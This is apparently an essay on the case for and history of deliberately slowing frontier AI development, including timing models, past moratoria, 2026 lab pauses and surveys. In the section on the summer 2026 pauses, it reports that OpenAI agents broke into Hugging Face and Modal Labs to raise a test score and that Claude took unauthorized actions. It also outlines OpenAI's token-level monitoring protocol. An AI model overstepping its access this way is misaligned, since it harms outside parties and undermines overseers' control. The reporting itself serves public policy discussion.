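A rival with much less computing power can eventually catch up with a leader that stops, because methods improve. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of 17 months to nearly four years for the rival with a tenth of the compute.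 A halt would probably slow research on methods, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

The leader keeps its advantage much longer if it slows down rather than stops. An eight-month halving time means the rival's effective compute grows about 2.8-fold a year even if it adds no chips. If the leader's effective compute still doubles each year, a rival that starts with a tenth as much needs more than six and a half years to catch up.

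Leavy (2026) states the most common form of this objection in the title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models and algorithms to steal and weaker models to distil. Distilling a model means using its output to train another.

Whether that is enough depends on how fast the follower could improve without copying. Suppose a leader gains 14 points a year on an ability index. A follower gains 4 points a year from its own research, plus one point a year from copying for each point by which it trails. It will then stay 10 points behind and match the leader's pace. If the leader slows to 7 points a year, the follower's pace falls from 14 to 9.6 after a year and keeps falling towards 7. But if the follower gains 9 points a year from its own research,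 it starts only 5 points behind and overtakes the slower leader after about 15 months. Slowing the leader therefore restrains a follower that relies heavily on copying, but not one whose own research is faster than the leader's new pace.

Some critics doubt that a small lead matters so much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It isn't clear which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much or for how long, or how a slightly better model would outweigh advantages in manufacturing, energy and alliances.

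Racing also creates security risks. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that if rivals see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action, even if the capabilities they fear are impossible. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten others. This is different from slowing down, and a slowdown led by American companies may not reassure rivals. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic".

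### Secrecy, enforcement and concentrated power

A limit that lets development continue needs someone to decide when the next step is safe. Within one country, a regulator can do this without building AI, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft they don't make. Companies show the regulator their methods in confidence and keep competing.

Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rival countries. To judge whether an American model is safe, an international body might need to see its developer's most valuable algorithms, and the United States would expect any Chinese staff to pass them on. Leaked algorithms would also help covert projects, which would reduce how long the limit could hold. The countries could share their methods openly, but the leader would give up its advantage. They could also stop all development with no procedure for approving the next step, but they would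 have no safe way to resume.

Limits on AI development are easiest to enforce on computing power. A few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, dominate the supply of advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Research on algorithms needs no such visible equipment, and the surveillance needed to rule it out worldwide would itself be alarming. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could use controls on computing power to prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, perhaps longer, but he doubts that a pause could last decades, because research could continue in secret.

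A strong enforcement system could also concentrate power. Carlsmith worries most about plans that merge AI development into a single project, or that rely on one country's military dominance to impose the rules. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight. A temporary halt could also become permanent, and the benefits of more advanced AI would then never arrive. Carlsmith notes that an unrestrained race can also concentrate power in a company or a government, and argues that rules with expiry dates and several independent supervisors would reduce the danger.

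Governments may not be able to wait for clearer evidence before deciding whether to slow AI development. *The Closing Window* argues that better algorithms, the spread of hardware and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could make later restraint difficult or impossible. Even people who don't want to slow development yet therefore have a reason to start building the means to do it.

### The price of delay for people alive today

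About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 6 million more deaths. Amodei, who argues for pacing, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The economic cost can be estimated in a similar way. If AI will eventually make the economy 20 percent larger than it would otherwise be, delaying the whole rise by a year costs about a fifth of one year's output. The actual losses from pacing may be smaller than in these examples, since people could still use existing models under a limit on new ones. New medicines also have to go through clinical trials, so delaying AI by a year doesn't always delay treatment by a year.

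Bostrom, a philosopher, works out how long people alive today should want to wait. The simplest version of the model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

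(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97 percent. Bostrom doesn't regard a risk that high as acceptable. The calculation only shows how much a very long life can outweigh in an average.

The more useful version allows for waiting while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Expected remaining life with a launch after t years is

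E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then, the chance that the launch goes well, and the long life that follows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. The formula gives these delays:

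| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the longest delays come from a high initial risk combined with fairly slow safety progress, because very slow progress usually makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Launching can be optimal even at a high risk. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is once the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19 percent.

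### Inputs that reverse the answer

The recommended delay is very sensitive to the assumptions. In the baseline case, the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Each variation changes one assumption, except for one row that changes two.

| Change to the model | Best delay |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Initial risk of 10% | none |
| Each year in the future counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years |
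| The same discount, and life is twice as good after launch | none |
| Life expectancy after launch is 60 years instead of 1,400 | 11 years |
| 0.75% of people die each year instead of 2.5% | 11 years |
| The aim is humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 29 years |

Carlsmith considers Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent too high. The lower rate, 0.75 percent, is the share of the world's population that now dies each year. It suits a short delay but is too low for one lasting decades, because the people alive today would be much older by then. The last row uses Carlsmith's figure for other existential risks and assumes that safe superintelligence would remove them. It also assumes, optimistically, that safety keeps improving by 10 percent a year for three decades, so 29 years is better read as "much longer" than as a forecast.

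The largest difference therefore comes from the moral choice of whose interests to count. Bostrom counts only those of people alive today. If future generations count as well, extinction is far worse than a delay. In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he originally planned to include an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it out to keep the paper from growing even longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Replying to similar criticism under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says the perspective of existing people may be part of a sensible moral view but isn't the whole of it.

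An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also weighed the danger of superintelligence against other risks to humanity. It found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If so, a company's leaders may want to launch earlier than would be best for humanity, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

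Bostrom's later models let the rate of safety progress vary. They assume that safety work goes fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study the system and use it to help them. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year after that, and slower from then on. In these models, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, a policy Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions, it is even better to speed up development.

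This plan conflicts with slowing development today only if current models are too different from dangerous ones for researchers to learn much from them. Amodei thinks they are already similar enough. The plan also assumes that developers can keep a finished system under control and that rivals will let them wait. If AI research accelerates sharply, there may be little time between a system that is useful to study and one that is too dangerous to keep, and a pause that starts late could miss that period.

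Another version of the model replaces a fixed delay with regular safety tests. Decision-makers launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, which works better than any launch date chosen in advance. But Bostrom's tests are only good at separating terrible systems from ones that aren't obviously terrible. They can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and they are useless if decision-makers ignore the results.

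People also differ in how long they should want to wait. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not live to see a launch delayed by five years, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the best delay.

### If AI research does not run away

The gain from a limit also depends on whether AI-driven research keeps accelerating. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it has begun to accelerate, but it may still run into bottlenecks. To see how much this matters, suppose the first doubling of some ability takes four months, each later doubling takes a constant multiple as long as the one before, and the ability becomes dangerous somewhere between the fifth doubling and the tenth.

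| Each doubling takes | Time for the first five doublings | Time for the next five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long as the last | 13 months | 4.4 months |
| As long as the last | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 times as long as the last | 33 months | 100 months |

In the first case, safety researchers have only about four months to study the models that matter most. A limit of one doubling every four months would give them 20 months. In the other two cases, the limit would add no time because growth never exceeds it.

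People who doubt that AI progress will run away therefore see little benefit in such a limit. They can point to the time it takes to build data centres and chip factories. Epoch AI expects these lead times to get longer as projects grow, which would slow the growth of computing power, and eventually of capabilities, even without a limit.

But if the sceptics are right, a speed limit of this kind would also do little harm. It would hardly ever apply, so it would delay few medicines and give rivals little chance to catch up, although companies would still have to pay for audits and accept inspectors. A halt or a steep cut in research computing power, by contrast, would delay progress even if AI would never have run away. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that slower, smoother development will be faster in the end. That could happen if pacing prevents an accident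 that would have led governments to shut down far more of the industry.

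## Cases of deliberate slowing, and what experts say they want

People have rarely slowed a technology on purpose while still developing it, so there are few cases to learn from. The best-known case outside AI comes from biology.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into a form that could multiply inside bacteria. The group feared such bacteria might escape a laboratory and spread disease.

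The halt lasted about seven months, and as far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed it. Biologists used the time to prepare a conference at Asilomar in California, where about 140 people agreed in February 1975 to resume most of the work. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on this model in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than biologists had feared. By 1978, researchers had made human insulin in bacteria.

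The moratorium shows that researchers can stop a defined list of experiments without a law, and that a temporary halt doesn't have to become permanent. It is unclear whether the halt prevented a disaster, because the experiments might not have caused one anyway.

AI differs from this case in three ways. The biologists could identify the worrying experiments by their ingredients, whereas the same training run can make a model better at both fixing software and attacking it. Most of the laboratories relied on public money, so their funders could enforce the guidelines, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors when it went public in November 2026. An AI company that ignores a limit can also use its new model to speed up its research, while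 a laboratory that broke the moratorium might have published first but could not have used its bacteria to design the next experiment.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes the company's reason, "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". One fear was that people would use the model to generate fake news, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. It said in August that misuse of that version or findings from its research partners could still change its release plan. It released the full model in November.

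OpenAI and its partners spent the nine months studying how convincing people found the text, how someone might misuse the model, and how to detect its output. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the restriction was becoming less useful, because two graduates of Brown University had already trained and published their own copy of the full model, and other developers had released larger ones. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give developers of future models a test case of a complete staged release.

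It is hard to say whether the caution helped, because GPT-2 might have done little harm even if OpenAI had released it all at once. The staged release also limited only who could use the model. OpenAI kept training new models, and the staged release did not reduce the jump to GPT-3, which followed in 2020 with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under its proposal, developers would use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies didn't quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer announced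 a pause and no government imposed one.

Berg's group had also relied on a letter, but that letter asked a small research community to give up a few experiments. The 2023 letter asked competing companies to give up their main line of work, and they had no way to check whether the others had stopped. It also applied to every model above GPT-4's level, regardless of its abilities. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from later that year, points out that such calls were not tied to tests for dangerous capabilities. It proposes that when a model fails such a test, its developer and other developers should pause related work until they have adequate precautions.

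### Company rules on when to test

Companies promised to test their models as the models grew, and three included specific numbers in their promises. Those three later loosened or dropped most of the numbers.

| Company | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months (2023) | Test after a fourfold rise, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training (2024) |
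| OpenAI | Test after every twofold rise in effective compute (2023) | Test new frontier systems before release, and after significant changes (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Aim to test after every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Test regularly, with no fixed multiple or interval (2025) |

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because a three-month schedule led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a fair point, since a poor test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. But models have been improving faster since then. At the current rate, their time horizon more than triples in six months, so the longer interval now allows much more growth between tests than it did in 2024.

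In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping would achieve little while competitors continued. The history of these rules is evidence that a company will change a voluntary limit when it becomes inconvenient, even if some of the changes have good technical reasons.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Several months later, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training after their own models had attacked outside systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents, which were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company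 to pause training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped:

- Straight after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored each kind of work separately.
- It paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
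- It put its largest planned RL run on hold, with no end date, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

The company was also cautious because early evidence suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It used the time to isolate its training environments from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

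This monitoring may slow the company down more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitored models need about 20 percent more computing power to run. If the company's total computing power is fixed, monitored work that used to take a year would take about 14.4 months. Unlike a pause, this slowdown lasts as long as the monitoring does, though it affects only monitored work and the company can buy more chips.

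Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own in July. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that they had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs.

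These partial pauses did not obviously slow the rise in Anthropic's capability scores. Its best internal models scored 175.8 on AECI in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, according to 机器之心. The scores rose 10.5 points in about three months, compared with roughly 7 at the recent trend of 29 points a year. Three scores with wide error bars can't rule out a small slowdown, and the models might have improved faster without the pauses. But a company can evidently stop its riskiest training for weeks and still advance quickly.

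### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from Amodei's essay. Anthropic said that no incident had caused the delay. It had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it mainly wanted to improve the alignment of the model and the protection of its model weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy).

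Anthropic is using the time to work on alignment and security. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, RL and inference (running finished models) to alignment and related projects. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and delayed full internal use of one frontier model, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has paused the general release of new frontier models. If Amodei isn't satisfied with progress by January, the delay will continue.

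Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and says the company may lengthen its own wait. In the simple model of a waiting period described earlier, ability doubles every 3.6 months without a wait. Anthropic's 14 days would lengthen the doubling time to 3.9 months, and the wait Amodei recommends would lengthen it to between 4.8 and 5.3 months.

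Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed, although share prices move for many reasons.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Roger Dearnaley replied that moving so many researchers to safety work is costly. Both could be right, since a company can schedule a useful pause during a natural gap in pretraining. Anthropic's figures on computing power for each training stage could help show whether it slowed down. If it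 used much less than usual for pretraining in December and no more than usual for RL, that would be strong evidence of a real slowdown.

The delay departs slightly from Anthropic's earlier position. In a report covered by Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*, the company said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants legislation that would limit every frontier developer. The legislation would set speed limits on AI that improves AI and block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up. This is similar to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would also apply to competitors.

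Nobody has measured whether any of these slowdowns made a later capability jump smaller. Anthropic's six-week delay could even make the next jump slightly larger, because if the effective compute available for a training run grows tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks. A useful test would compare the first model after the delay with its predecessor, using the same index and the same intermediate checkpoints as for earlier models. But one model from one company wouldn't show what would have happened without the delay. Separating the effect of slowing down from ordinary variation between models would require several delays of different lengths, with records of what each company did during them.

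### The employees' letter

The clearest statement from people who build these systems is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published in July. Its signatories include Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI research. The letter's website listed 1,171 signatures at one point, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324.

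The letter's signatories ask for the ability to slow down, a weaker request than asking companies to slow down now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thinks this is one reason so many people signed. Signatories disagree about what should happen next. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, while Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, says survival depends on it. Nate Soares, who wanted a stronger letter, complains that the wording plays down the danger of extinction.

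The signatories are also a minority of staff. Andrew Trask compared the names on the website with employee numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed (546 of 5,567), 3.3 percent of OpenAI's (350 of 10,473) and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff (199 of 10,219). Employees who didn't sign may still agree, since some may not have seen the letter and others may avoid public statements. Because signing was voluntary, the list can't show what the typical employee thinks. It is mainly useful as evidence that senior people at competing companies share the concern and are willing to say so publicly.

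Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of the letter. OpenAI instead cites the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability. The letter can't have caused the first stoppages, because OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the incident, which it disclosed a week before the letter came out. The letter may have made it easier to keep work on hold.

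### Surveys of researchers and the public

Surveys can reach people who would not sign a letter. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Among other things, it asked them what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed | Share of answers |
|---|---|
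| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

Slightly more researchers preferred faster progress (38 percent) than slower (35 percent). About 15 percent of those invited took part, and they may differ from the rest. The answers are also three years old. "Current speed" then meant the pace of 2023, before reasoning models and before AI agents did much research, so someone who preferred that pace might now want a considerable slowdown.

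Experts agree much more when the question includes a condition. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a 2023 survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought AGI laboratories should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work.) But "sufficiently" is open to interpretation, so two people can both agree with the statement and never agree that a particular model has met the condition. The sample was also small and consisted of people who already worked on such questions.

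The American public seems more cautious than AI researchers. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such limits, but the independent Gallup survey also found that most adults favored safety rules over faster development.

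Neither question mentioned what people might lose from a delay. Someone who supports safety rules in general may feel differently about a year's wait for a cancer treatment, or about a rival country taking the lead. To find out how much delay people would accept, a survey would have to specify how long the delay would last, how much it is expected to reduce risk, and which benefits would arrive later.
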